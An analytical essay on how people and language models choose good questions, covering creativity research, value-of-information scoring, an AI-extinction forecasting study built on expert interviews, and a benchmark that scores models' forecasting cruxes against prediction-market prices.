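Five years after graduation, the researchers traced 27 of the 31 and asked whether they still made art and whether they had dealers, gallery shows or sales. According to Sawyer, those who had explored most at school were far more successful, and eight of the eleven who had explored least had given up art altogether. He calls the findings decisive, which seems too strong for 27 people. With eight of eleven giving up, the true rate for students like them could be anywhere from about 43% to 90%. In *The Artists Project*, an appendix to his book on the later stages of the research, Freeman (1994) confirms that the problem finders seemed to gain the most recognition early on. He adds that being gregarious and able to withstand the pressures of the art world also helped.

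The results were much less clear after eighteen years. Csikszentmihalyi reports that some of the most promising students were by then working in real estate, teaching, or remodelling old houses, and that one had a thriving plumbing business. The women at the school, whom the drawing experiment left out, had done better than the men on the project's creativity tests, and their teachers had thought them more promising. Yet none of the women was known professionally or exhibiting, while at least half a dozen of the men were becoming established. He concluded that studying individuals alone cannot explain creative success, because other people decide whose work counts.

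That conclusion also affects what the five-year follow-up can show. Shows and sales depend on money, contacts and prejudice as well as on the work, so a career is a poor measure of the ability to find good problems. A student who realized early on that he would be happier as a plumber may have asked himself an excellent question, though he would have no shows or sales.

Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed outcomes. *Problem finding in art*, a page from the Dutch arts university HKU, says that Moore replicated it in 1985 with middle-school pupils who wrote instead of drawing. But Abdulla's 2016 dissertation, *A Systematic Review and a Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Problem Finding and Creativity*, cites work by Bouchard and Drauden, who used a similar method in 1976. They found that people who did more at the formulation stage did worse at solving the problem, the opposite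 of what Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels had found.

### A fifth stage of development?

Jean Piaget had described four stages of mental development in childhood, ending with formal operations, when young people learn to reason systematically about hypotheses. In 1975 Patricia Arlin, who later linked wisdom to finding questions, proposed that some adults go on to a fifth stage. She regarded formal operations as a problem-solving stage and the fifth as a problem-finding stage.

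Her proposal predicts that everyone who does well at problem finding will also have reached formal operations, but that many people who have reached formal operations will do badly at problem finding.

The correlation between the two abilities is a poor test of Arlin's claim that problem finding requires formal reasoning. If 30 of 100 people passed both tests, 40 passed only the formal reasoning test and 30 failed both, the results would fit her claim exactly, but the correlation would be only .43. If all 100 passed the reasoning test, she could still be right, but there would be no correlation.

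Abdulla reports that Arlin found a significant relationship, but Cropper, Meck and Ash repeated her study in 1977 and found none. That counts against her claim, unless nearly all of their participants had already reached formal operations. Even a successful replication would not have shown that problem finding is a stage of development. Nearly everyone who can juggle can also catch a ball, but juggling isn't a developmental stage. To establish a stage, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and see the abilities appear in the predicted order.

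Children also seem able to do something like problem finding. When Abdulla Alabbasi and colleagues asked 90 sixth graders (normally aged eleven or twelve) to list problems in their lives, the group came up with between 235 and 269 different problems for each of three topics. Arlin could answer that listing problems is much easier than what she meant by finding them. That may be right, but then the two need different tests.

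### Forty studies and a small correlation

Researchers have studied problem finding far less than problem solving. Abdulla searched four databases for titles published from 1950 to 2015 and found 16,848 on problem solving and 125 on problem finding. He then combined the results of 40 studies that had measured both problem finding and creativity, with 6,649 participants in total, and later published the analysis with Paek, Cramond and Runco. The average correlation between the two was .22, with a 95% confidence interval from .11 to .32.

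A correlation of .22 is real but modest. Suppose researchers give a large group tests of problem finding and creativity. If the two were unrelated, half of the people in the top half on problem finding would also be in the top half on creativity. With a correlation of .22, about 57% would be, or between about 54% and 60% across the confidence interval. Differences in problem finding account for roughly 5% of the variance in creativity scores.

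A correlation this low suggests that choosing questions isn't simply creativity, or at least that the tests measure different things. But unreliable tests also lower correlations. If both tests had a reliability of .6, which would not be unusual, a true correlation of about .37 would show up as .22.

The studies behind the average also disagree with one another. The strength of the relation varied with the participants' age, the kind of task, and how researchers scored divergent thinking, the ability to produce many varied ideas from an open prompt such as "list uses for a toothbrush". It did not vary with what researchers called problem finding. This may mean that the variety of names, of which Abdulla and Cramond found 13, did not distort the results. It could also mean that the names are nearly useless as a guide to what a study measured, because different researchers use the same word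 for different tasks.

Studies disagree about how closely problem finding is related to divergent thinking. Abdulla Alabbasi and colleagues compiled a list of eleven that compared the two. One study of 23 people found a correlation of .75, another of 115 people using ill-structured problems found −.17, and a third of 205 people found no significant correlation. The results differ partly because some researchers counted problems while others rated them. Among 60 undergraduates, those who were better at divergent thinking came up with more problems (a correlation of .41), but their problems were no better (−.08).

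The test that these researchers gave their sixth graders measures problem finding by counting. For instance, it asks children to list problems they might have with their friends, and tells them that the problems can be imaginary and that more is better. Scorers count the problems and the categories they fall into, and give points for originality when hardly any other child thought of the same problem. The originality score adds very little, because its correlation with the number of problems was between .96 and .98. A child who listed forty imaginary problems would score higher than one who listed only the real problem between her and her best friend.

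The children's scores on this test correlated strongly with how many uses they could think of for a spoon, a wheel and a toothbrush (.70), but only weakly with how many things they could see in abstract shapes (.14). So the test may partly measure how readily a child fills a page with written suggestions. That skill is useful, but counting problems would not measure what the clinic's adviser lacked, which was the ability to notice one question, why people were ringing, and see that it mattered more than the others.

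### Goals that people leave out

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) measured something closer to the adviser's mistake. In *Generating Objectives*, they tested how well people can say what they want from a decision. In three studies, participants listed their objectives for a decision that mattered to them, and later identified which objectives were personally relevant. They had left out nearly half of the relevant objectives, and they rated the missing ones as almost as important as those they had thought of unaided. The paper reports the same pattern in a strategic decision at a high-tech company.

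The man from the previous section, who was thinking of a job in another city, might list salary, rent and schools as his goals. If a friend then asked whether he also cared about seeing his parents, he might say that this mattered as much as the rent. Leaving out a goal like this is a failure of framing, and it could easily have led him to choose the wrong city even after comparing the two carefully on the other three.

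This way of measuring also avoids much of the earlier difficulty about values, because the standard is each participant's own later judgment, and the researchers don't have to decide which goals people ought to have. That judgment is the method's weak point, since people shown a sensible goal may agree with it because it sounds like something a responsible person would want, and may even talk themselves into thinking it important. Some of the "omitted" goals may therefore be ones the participants never had, though it seems unlikely that nearly half of them are.

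The finding casts some doubt on the idea that a well-informed agent could choose questions by calculation, because such an agent would need a list of its goals, and these participants couldn't fully list their own.

### Teaching people to formulate problems

Michael Mumford, Roni Reiter-Palmon and their colleagues have done much of the work on whether people can learn to formulate problems better. They call the ability problem construction, and in their model it is the first step in creative problem solving, before gathering information, combining concepts, and producing and evaluating ideas. In an experiment that Redmond, Mumford and Teach published in 1993, students worked on a marketing problem under a leader. When the leader encouraged them to think about the problem before trying to solve it, their solutions were better and more original. An experiment like this shows the immediate effect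 of a prompt, but it is harder to establish whether students go on to formulate problems well without one.

Abdulla Alabbasi and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that training in problem finding is the most effective way to improve creativity. One reason for caution is the quality of research on creativity training as a whole. In 2004 Scott, Leritz and Mumford combined 70 studies and found that trained people outperformed untrained people by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but the studies had only about 60 participants each, and the better-designed ones tended to find smaller effects.

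*The Impact of Creativity Training on Creative Performance* (Sio and Lortie-Forgues, 2024) reviewed five decades of this research, covering 844 measured effects from 169 studies, 48 of them unpublished. The average effect was 0.53 standard deviations before any correction. Several methods indicated a strong publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish successes and leave failures unpublished. Correcting for it reduced the estimate to between 0.29 and 0.32.

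A rough calculation shows how small studies can produce an inflated average. Suppose training raises scores by 0.3 standard deviations, and many research teams each compare 30 trained people with 30 untrained ones. A team will get a statistically significant result only if it happens to observe a difference of about 0.52 or more, which about one team in five will. If only those teams publish, the published results will average about 0.66, more than twice the true effect.

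With an effect of 0.53, the average trained person would do better than about 70% of untrained people, and with an effect of 0.3, better than about 62%. The smaller effect is still worthwhile, and larger than the average of 0.16 that Sio and Lortie-Forgues quote from a review of 747 trials in education. But even the corrected figure of 0.3 may be too high. Sio and Lortie-Forgues found methodological weaknesses in a large share of the studies, with little sign of improvement over the decades. These weaknesses probably inflated the results in ways that a correction for publication bias does not remove. Sio and Lortie-Forgues also note that some developers sell the programmes they evaluate.

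All of this concerns creativity training in general, and only some of that training deals with choosing questions. Sio and Lortie-Forgues mention a review of 67 courses that found 134 techniques, including encouraging people to be open to new experiences and creating a safe atmosphere. Researchers often judge the results by how many ideas people produce and how varied and unusual those ideas are. A course could achieve the whole gain of 0.3 by teaching people to think of more uses for a toothbrush, without making them any better at noticing that a client has asked the wrong question. The corrected figure therefore doesn't estimate how well people learn to formulate problems. At most, it gives a reason to doubt claims that such training has very large effects.

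The evidence on forgotten goals is narrower but more relevant. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, distinguished two reasons why people leave goals out. They may not think broadly enough and miss a whole area of concern, or they may think of the area but not think hard enough to spell out everything in it. The job-seeker who forgets his parents makes the first mistake. He makes the second if he remembers that money matters but considers only salary and rent, and not the cost of selling his house.

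In three experiments, Bond and colleagues tested ways to help people list objectives. They gave people sample objectives, arranged objectives by category, or challenged them to do better, sometimes with a warning that important objectives were missing. People listed more objectives, with no loss of quality, when they were given category names or when the challenge came with the warning. The other methods helped less.

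An adviser could easily start using these techniques right away. Before the clinic's manager asked about phone lines, the adviser could have told her that she had probably left out an important goal, or given her headings such as patients, staff and money to help her think of more. She might then have written down that patients shouldn't have to ring for a routine result, which would have led her away from the question about lines. But she might equally have ended up with fifteen goals without knowing which two mattered most.

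## Scoring a question by what its answer would change

One way to rank possible questions is by how much each answer would change one's belief about some larger question. Forecasters call the larger question the target question, or sometimes the ultimate question. A crux is a smaller question whose answer would change one's belief about the target, and its value of information is the expected size of that change.

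The term has two meanings, which can rank the same questions in opposite orders. In information theory, it means how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty. In decision theory, it means how much an answer is expected to improve a choice, and in that sense the clinic's most valuable question was why patients ring. Researchers who score questions have mostly used the first meaning, because they can apply it without knowing what anyone will do with the answer.

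### Uncertainty in bits

Suppose the clinic's manager wants to know whether the clinic will lose its funding next year, and thinks there is a 30% chance that it will. Information theorists measure the uncertainty of a yes-or-no question by its entropy. If the probability of "yes" is x, the entropy is

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x).

The entropy of a yes-or-no question is 1 bit when the probability of a yes is 50%, 0.881 bits at 30%, 0.469 bits at 10% or 90%, and 0 when the answer is settled.

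The value of a crux is then

VOI = H(p) − q·H(p₁) − (1 − q)·H(p₀).

Here p is the manager's current probability for the target, and q is the probability that the answer to the crux will be "yes". Her probability for the target moves to p₁ if the answer is "yes" and to p₀ if it is "no". The formula takes her current uncertainty and subtracts the uncertainty she can expect to have once she knows the answer. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition to test how well AI systems come up with cruxes.

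She can't choose the four numbers freely, because p has to equal q·p₁ + (1 − q)·p₀. If she expects to be more worried whichever way the crux turns out, she ought to be more worried already.

Crux A is whether the council's draft budget will cut health spending, which she thinks is as likely as not. A cut would raise her probability of losing the funding to 50%, and no cut would lower it to 10%. The value of A is 0.881 − 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.469, or about 0.147 bits.

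Crux B is whether the body that funds the clinic will announce that it is shutting down. She gives this a 2% chance. If it happened, she would be 90% sure of losing the money, and if it didn't, her probability would fall from 30% to about 28.8%. The value of B is about 0.023 bits, less than a sixth of A's, because the announcement that would greatly change her estimate will probably never come, and its absence would barely change it.

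### When the answer has to change a decision

Now suppose the manager can protect the clinic by moving it into a cheaper building. The move costs £60,000. If she stays and the funding ends, the clinic loses £100,000. Moving is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of losing the funding is at least 0.6.

At 30% she stays where she is. The answer to crux A could raise her estimate to 50% or lower it to 10%, but she would stay in both cases, so it is worth nothing to this decision. The answer to crux B could raise her estimate to 90%, and then she would move, spending £60,000 to avoid an expected loss of £90,000. That £30,000 gain has a 2% chance of happening, so B is worth £600 and now ranks above A.

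It reverses again if the move is cheaper. The table gives the value of each crux at three prices for the move. It also includes a third crux, C, which has a 10% chance of a "yes" that would make the loss certain. A "no" to C would leave the probability of the loss at about 22%.

| Crux | Value in bits | Average change in probability | Value if moving costs £60,000 | £40,000 | £20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
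| A | 0.147 | 20 points | £0 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| B | 0.023 | 2.4 points | £600 | £1,000 | £0 |
| C | 0.194 | 14 points | £4,000 | £6,000 | £0 |

At £20,000 the manager would move even without asking anything, and only A can talk her out of it.

The third column shows another measure of a question's usefulness, the average absolute change in belief, which some researchers call impact. It ranks A above C, while bits rank C above A. Jonathan Nelson surveyed the main measures in *Psychological Review* in 2005, and Dai and colleagues cite his survey to support the point that different measures can rank the same questions differently. Other measures use likelihood ratios, which measure how strongly an answer favours one outcome over the other. A "yes" to B multiplies the odds of losing the funding by 21, and a "yes" to A multiplies them by only 2.3, so someone who considers only how strong a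 "yes" is would choose B. Critics usually object that this measure ignores how likely the "yes" is.

Entropy also assumes a particular decision. It gives the right value for someone whose only task is to state a probability and whose reward follows the logarithmic scoring rule. Under the Brier score, a related rule, the value of a crux is the average squared change in probability, which is 0.04 for A and about 0.007 for B. A forecaster in a tournament may want exactly that. Someone deciding whether to sign a lease needs a different calculation, but bits are a reasonable default when nobody knows yet which decisions will depend on the target.

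### Asking experts what would change their minds

From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use forecasts, tried to produce high-value questions about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. This topic is a good case for cruxes because nobody can wait for the answer.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues describe the method in *Conditional Trees* (2024). They interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting, for about an hour each. Each interviewee first estimated the probability of human extinction from AI, defined as fewer than 5,000 people being alive at some point before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. The interviewer then asked for events that were at least 10% likely to happen by 2030 and would raise that probability a lot. The interviewee picked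 the best candidate, filled in some detail, and said what the probability of extinction would be if it happened. Usually they then did the same for 2050 and 2070, supposing each time that the earlier events had occurred. The chain of events is a conditional tree.

The 10% floor would have excluded crux B. The floor is sensible for finding questions that yield many bits of information, but less so for finding the rare event that ought to change a policy.

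A team of writers turned the experts' suggestions into 75 forecasting questions, losing some of what the experts had meant. Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute rating each question. The researchers used these and other ratings to cut the list, and the same eight people spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. In the end they had rated 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets.

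For every question, a forecaster gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of extinction if it did. Forecasters didn't have to state the probability of extinction if the event did not happen, because it follows from the rule that the present belief is the weighted average of the two later ones.

McCaslin and colleagues then had to compare people with very different starting beliefs. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25% on average. That belief has an entropy of about 0.025 bits, which is the most any question can be worth to somebody who holds it. The experts averaged 17%, or about 0.66 bits. The researchers therefore divided each question's value by the person's own entropy and called the result the percentage of maximum value. A question that would settle the target completely scores 100%. The manager's crux A would score about 17% on this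 scale, and crux B about 3%.

### A ninefold advantage

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times more informative (about 1.2% against 0.12%), a statistically significant difference (p = .025). Among questions resolving later, the gap was eleven times but not statistically significant (p = .10).

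McCaslin and colleagues find the large gap between the interview questions and those from forecasting sites unsurprising, because people who post questions on such sites are not usually trying to inform anybody about extinction. One question, about whether a language model will beat a top grandmaster at chess, scored 0.00%. The researchers add that the comparison is still useful to anyone who has been taking questions from these sites. The interview questions also had an advantage because most had passed a first round that favoured high ratings, although the researchers deliberately kept two from the bottom half.

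The absolute scores are low. The best question overall, about AI systems unintentionally killing over a million people and the world failing to respond effectively, scored 6.3%. The best question for 2030, about whether AI systems would be preventing large numbers of people from using their money, voting or moving freely, scored 3.55%. In both cases one person accounts for most of the score. For the 2030 question, one forecaster gave the event a 0.5% probability but said it would raise their estimate of the probability of extinction a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%. This answer scored 25% of the maximum, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. Without the 25% answer, the 2030 advantage drops from about tenfold to six- or sevenfold.

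McCaslin and colleagues kept such answers in, reasoning that an outlier among eight people may represent a real faction among eight hundred. That is a fair argument. But two months earlier, in the one-minute round, the same forecaster had given answers about the same question that were worth 1.8% of the maximum.

The group's ratings for 2030 were unstable. Across people and questions, the correlation between the quick and slow ratings was 0.03, so the quick ratings were no use for predicting the slow ones. In the quick round, all the forecasters who rated a question about revenue from deep learning gave answers that made it worthless, but it came second in the slow round. For the later questions the correlation was 0.99, but that depends heavily on the top question, which scored well in both rounds because of one outlier. Without the top two questions, the correlations for individual questions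 were between 0.1 and 0.4. One would hope for some change when people spend twenty minutes instead of one. After a correction for the number of comparisons, no question in the main survey was significantly better than any other. The study provides decent evidence for its small size that interviews produce better questions than popularity does, but almost no evidence about which of the interview questions is best.

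### Whose uncertainty?

Eleven experts who were worried about AI also rated some of the questions, with four to six rating each one. They agreed with the superforecasters on a few. But the question they rated highest, whether there would still be no AI system by 2070 that was both generally capable and demonstrably safe, scored 14.7% with them and 0.37% with the superforecasters. The superforecasters valued a question about whether extinction-level pathogens would become feasible, which the experts ranked near the bottom.

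The formula uses a person's own probabilities, so a question's value can differ from person to person. Two people who disagree about the target will often disagree about which question to ask next, even if neither has made a mistake. An adviser therefore has to work out which answers would change the client's beliefs, which may not be the answers that would change the adviser's own.

Predicting which questions other people will find informative seems to be difficult. Before the experts gave their ratings, the researchers asked five colleagues who knew these experts' views well to pick the questions the experts would find informative. For 2030, the colleagues' ratings had a strong negative correlation with the experts' own. The experts' second-highest-rated question was one that the researchers had included at random from the bottom half. With so few experts per question, these results could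 be chance, but they don't support the idea that people can choose questions for others by imagining what they think.

Forecasters can also disagree about whether an answer should raise or lower their estimates. When the Forecasting Research Institute posted a summary of the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked why the experts thought extinction more than twice as likely after a warning shot, such as AI systems locking people out of their bank accounts, than without one. Such an event might also frighten governments into acting. The institute replied that only four to six experts had rated each question, that this kind of incident might not provoke much of a reaction, and that in a related project, where the warning shots killed many people, a similar group had said they would lower their estimates. A question can score high on value of information because of a large update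 in either direction, even if that update rests on a mistake.

McCaslin and colleagues list further limits. There is little evidence that anybody can forecast decades ahead. People also find it hard to say what they would believe if something happened, and the forecasters often began with incoherent answers, such as rating extinction together with some event as more likely than extinction overall. All the raters were either worried experts or sceptical superforecasters, so the study can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of worry. The method also takes a lot of work, with more than 20 interviews, 75 questions to write, and long surveys that the experts were reluctant to fill in.

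These questions may also leave out much of what changes a forecast. The superforecasters rated the main set in July 2023. When seven of them answered another survey in early 2024, their average probability of extinction was 0.94%, nearly four times the earlier figure, although none of the questions had resolved. Most of the rise came from two people, and the researchers suggest that either news about AI or the exercise itself may have caused it.

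### Asking language models for cruxes

In the interviews, people predicted how they would change their minds. Dai and colleagues wanted to see beliefs actually change, so they turned to Polymarket, a site where people bet money on events. A contract that pays a dollar if an event happens and trades at 24 cents implies a probability of about 24%. The price tracks traders' beliefs over time, so Dai and colleagues could look up how it moved when a crux resolved.

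Their benchmark has four steps. They first chose the targets, yes-or-no market questions that had resolved by March 2026. They left out sports, cryptocurrency and weather, and dropped markets that had little trading or whose price stayed close to 0 or 1. This cut 108,101 markets to 293. For each, they picked a random 30-day window starting in September 2025 or later.

Then they gave a language model the target question, the date, and up to ten news articles from before the window, but no web search. The model had to write one question that would resolve inside the window and be informative about the target, and it could not repeat the target with an earlier deadline. Eight models did this for all 293 targets.

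In the third step another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched the news to decide whether the answer was "yes" or "no" and exactly when it became known. A further model checked the times, so that cruxes settled by the same event got the same timestamp. People who checked a sample of about 20 cruxes from each model agreed with the result 92.6% of the time.

Finally, Dai and colleagues compared the target's average price in the 24 hours before that moment with its average in the 24 hours after. If the price was p before and p′ after, the crux scored

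KL = p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A model's score was its average divergence over all 293 targets. A crux that nobody could settle scored zero, so vagueness did not raise a model's score.

Dai and colleagues need a different formula from the earlier one because they can see what the price did after the answer that came, but not what it would have done after the other answer, and they don't know q. The manager's crux A shows why the substitution works. If the council cuts health spending, her belief rises from 30% to 50%, a divergence of 0.126 bits. If it doesn't, her belief falls to 10%, a divergence of 0.168 bits. The average is 0.147 bits, which is the value of A. They observe only one of the two numbers for each crux, but over many cruxes the average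 comes out right, as long as prices are on average neither too high nor too low. Dai and colleagues checked this condition on 2,088 cases and found that it held to within one percentage point at every price level.

Averaging the drop in entropy instead of the divergence would give the same expected value, but the divergence is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample. After a budget cut, for example, the manager's uncertainty rises from 0.881 bits to 1, so the drop in entropy would give this useful news a score of −0.119.

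The random baseline for these scores is the average over all hours in the window, which is what a model would get if its cruxes resolved at random times. The oracle is the score for the best hour, picked with hindsight.

| Question writer | Average divergence (bits) | 95% interval | Average drop in entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 0.009–0.023 | 0.017 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 | 0.007–0.020 | 0.011 |
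| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 0.007–0.019 | 0.009 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.012 | 0.003–0.020 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.012 | 0.005–0.018 | 0.007 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 | 0.005–0.016 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 | 0.005–0.015 | 0.010 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 0.005–0.013 | 0.011 |
| *Random baseline* | 0.007 | 0.006–0.009 | 0.009 |
| *Oracle* | 0.129 | 0.100–0.157 | 0.199 |

The first three models beat the random baseline by a statistically significant margin and the other five did not. The margins are small, though. The market price moved by an average of 2.7 percentage points around the time one of Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes resolved, compared with 1.9 points around a random moment. The eight tests were also not corrected for multiple comparisons.

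The oracle makes the gap look worse than it is. Some of the biggest price moves come from surprises that nobody could have asked about in advance, or from noise, so no question writer could get near 0.129. The benchmark doesn't include human question writers, whose scores would have given a better idea of what is achievable.

### Does the score measure good questions?

The models' scores correlated at 0.90 with a general capability index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from more than 50 benchmarks. With only eight models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.53 to 0.98. The result is still striking because the scoring doesn't refer to capability. The scores also rose with the models' skill at forecasting the same targets. However, the weaker models are mostly older, so some of the correlation may reflect knowledge of recent events. GPT-3.5 Turbo's training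 data stops in 2021, for example, and ten news articles can't fill a four-year gap. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that giving every model the same articles controls for such differences but does not remove them.

They also tested whether the cruxes improve forecasts. Three other models forecast each target, first on their own and then after reading one crux and its eventual answer. With Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes, the forecasters' Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. Cruxes from all eight models improved the forecasts, and those from higher-scoring models tended to help more (a correlation of 0.65). This is probably the best evidence that the score captures something useful, because it doesn't depend on timing. GPT-5.4 was an exception, ranking third on the benchmark but helping the forecasters only a little. Many of its cruxes were about announcements and statements of intent, which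 can move a market without revealing much about what will happen.

The drop in entropy, in the last column of the table, estimates the same quantity as the divergence, yet it moves DeepSeek V3.1 up to second place, GPT-3.5 Turbo up to fourth and GPT-5.4 down to sixth. Dai and colleagues have good reasons to prefer the divergence, and Claude Opus 4.6 comes first on both. But when two valid estimates disagree this much, 293 questions are not enough to rank the models.

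Two examples show how the benchmark scores questions. One target was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by the end of the year. Five models asked whether the police would arrest a suspect. The police made arrests on 25 October, and the market price went from about 24% to 43%, which gave each of these cruxes 0.135 bits. DeepSeek V3.1 asked whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The charges came four days later, when traders had already taken the arrests into account, and the crux scored 0.002. This looks right, because anyone waiting for the charges would have learned the news late.

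The other target was whether the K-pop group NewJeans, then in a contract dispute with its label, would perform again in 2025. The group's return was announced on 12 November, and the price jumped. Four models had cruxes that this event settled, and each received 0.502 bits. One of these cruxes was Llama 3.3 70B's question of whether the members would make a public statement about their plans. This was a poor question, because a statement that they would never perform together again would also have made the answer "yes", so the answer doesn't show which way to update. It scored as well as GPT-5.4's question about formal talks on restarting the group, because two cruxes that resolve at the same moment always get the same score. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's question about the announcement of a specific new group activity was sensible but scored 0.0007.

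So the benchmark mostly measures whether a model can name an event that will coincide with a shift in the market. Dai and colleagues list this among their assumptions, since other news may arrive in the same 48 hours. Averaging over hundreds of targets reduces the effect of luck, but a model could still gain an advantage by asking questions so broad that almost any news will settle them.

The opposite problem affects the 64.2% of cruxes that resolved "no", mostly because the event hadn't happened by the deadline. When a month passes without an arrest, traders lower their estimates a little every day, so the price barely moves at the deadline. The price change in the 48 hours around the deadline therefore misses most of the information. This gives a model that asks about things likely to happen soon an advantage over one that asks about equally informative things that may not.

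An appendix to the paper checks the cruxes without using prices. Across all eight models, the answer to the crux was "yes" in 32.4% of the cases where the target event later happened and 29.5% of the cases where it didn't, a difference that is not distinguishable from zero. The difference was 11 or 12 points for the three strongest models, which is more promising, but none of those figures is clearly above zero on its own. The check also assumes that a "yes" always makes the target event more likely. Whether a ceasefire will hold is a good crux for whether a war will spread, but a "yes" makes the spread less likely. If the cruxes include both kinds, their effects would cancel out in the average.

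Dai and colleagues also say that their test uses past events. It therefore can't fairly evaluate the newest models, which may have read about those events in training. A live version would solve that but would take months to produce a score.

### Who chose the target?

In both projects, the target question was chosen in advance. McCaslin and colleagues choose the target in a preliminary step, before question generation begins, and note that the relevance of everything else in a tree depends on the outcome at its end. Their interviewees had an hour to come up with questions that would help answer one about extinction, and no opportunity to say that a different question about AI mattered more. CruxBench takes its targets from Polymarket markets that attracted enough betting, and a good crux for the return of NewJeans counts for as much as a good crux for a recession. Both projects measure how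 well somebody breaks a question down, which is a real part of asking well that accuracy scores miss, but they don't measure whether the question was worth breaking down.

At the clinic, the target question might have been whether five phone lines would bring the average wait under half a minute. An excellent crux would be whether the clinic will still get about 40 calls an hour next month. Asking why people are calling would score close to zero, just as it had no value when the manager could only add or remove lines. A model trained to maximise this score would learn not to ask why people are calling.

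One could score the adviser's target in the same way, as a crux for a larger question such as whether patients will be satisfied with the clinic. It would score badly, and the question of why people call would score better. But somebody would still have to choose patient satisfaction as the target, rather than the clinic's costs or the health of people who never manage to call.

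## Wording a question so that it can be settled

Someone who has found a question worth asking still has to word it so that it can be settled, because a crux that nobody can settle is no help, however important it sounds. A forecasting question is resolvable if its wording lets outsiders agree later on what the answer was. Forecasters call the work of producing such a question operationalisation.

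But the wording also changes the question. A worry usually starts as a rough picture of something going wrong. To turn it into a question that can be settled, a writer has to choose an event, a threshold, a date, a source that will report the answer, and rules for awkward cases. Each of these choices leaves out part of the picture.

### From a worry to a question

One expert whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed feared a "warning shot" in which AI systems lock many people out of an important administrative domain, for instance by blacklisting them. The expert imagined that this would do significant harm and the response would be inadequate, perhaps a clumsy workaround or security measures for show. A team of writers turned this into the question about people losing access to their money, votes or freedom of movement, which later scored highest among the questions for 2030.

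The writers first had to replace "some important administrative domain" with particular events. They chose five, and the answer is "yes" if AI systems are responsible for any one of them. They gave each event a threshold and looked up existing figures for comparison.

| People lose access to | Smallest case that counts | Existing figure for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 1% of a country's people, or assets worth 0.5% of GDP, for a year | UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/20 |
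| Voting | 5% of voting-age citizens, in a national election | About 2.5% of voting-age people in the US cannot vote because of felony convictions |
| Travel | Just over 3% of residents, for three months | 81,000 people were on the US No Fly List in 2016 |
| The internet | Just over 10% of the population, for three months | None |
| Some kinds of housing or jobs | Just over 5% of citizens, for a year | About 0.2% of the US population is on a sex offender registry |

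The list leaves out other domains the expert might have had in mind. If an AI system wrongly stopped the pensions of a tenth of a country's old people, the answer would still be "no". The thresholds are also uneven. The voting threshold is twice the existing figure, while the travel threshold is more than a hundred times the share of Americans that the No Fly List would represent. An AI system could bar 2% of US residents, more than six million people, from flying without making the answer "yes".

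"By 2030" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. A freeze on people's money also has to last a year, so one that starts a few months before the deadline doesn't count, although it would frighten the expert just as much.

The writers didn't say what source would settle the question. Journalists would surely notice if a tenth of the people in a democracy lost internet access for three months. It is less clear who would establish that an AI system had kept 5% of voters from the polls, especially if the government wanted to keep it secret.

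The question's wording settles some awkward cases in advance. Blocking a part of the internet that is already illegal doesn't count, which excludes ordinary law enforcement. But a government could ban a website and have an AI system block it the next day, and that wouldn't count either. The wording also leaves open what it means for an AI system to be "responsible". If a fraud model flags an account and a bank clerk approves every flag without reading it, two careful people could disagree about whether the model or the clerk froze the account.

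The biggest loss is that the finished question leaves out the inadequate response. A lockout that lasts a year is some evidence that nobody dealt with it well, so the question partly captures the idea. But the people who forecast on it were not forecasting the expert's event, in which the authorities had already responded badly. That difference may be part of the answer to the reader who wondered why the experts thought such an incident made extinction more likely.

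### What the writers were trying to do

McCaslin and colleagues tried to word each question so that it kept as much of the expert's intent as possible and was easy to resolve. They also tried to raise its value of information by adjusting thresholds and removing conditions that made the answer too predictable. Each writer drafted several versions, looked for cases where the answer would come out wrong, and considered how much effort the wording would require of forecasters. The person who had conducted the interview had the final say.

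The aims can conflict. McCaslin and colleagues say they sometimes changed a question to make the event more probable, usually by dropping conditions, which also made the question simpler. A condition about a bad response would have made the lockout less probable and the question longer, and would have required a definition of "bad". Still, the question that the superforecasters rated highest, about AI systems causing large-scale deaths, does include an ineffective response.

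A writer who can't define a term can name somebody to judge whether it applies. Another expert's suggested warning sign was the development of an AI system that is advanced, makes plans and is strategically aware, as the researcher Joe Carlsmith defines it. The finished question is whether Carlsmith will say by 2030 that he is at least 90% confident that such a system exists, with a panel of experts as backup. This keeps the whole concept, but forecasters now have to predict Carlsmith's caution as well as the technology. If he never goes above 85% on such matters, the answer will be "no" even if such a system exists.

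McCaslin also rated the novelty of the experts' suggestions about AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) before and after the writers worked on them. She compared each with the most similar question already on a forecasting site, scoring it 0 if an existing question covered it completely and 1 if nothing like it existed. The 31 suggestions averaged 0.67 and the 29 finished questions averaged 0.71.

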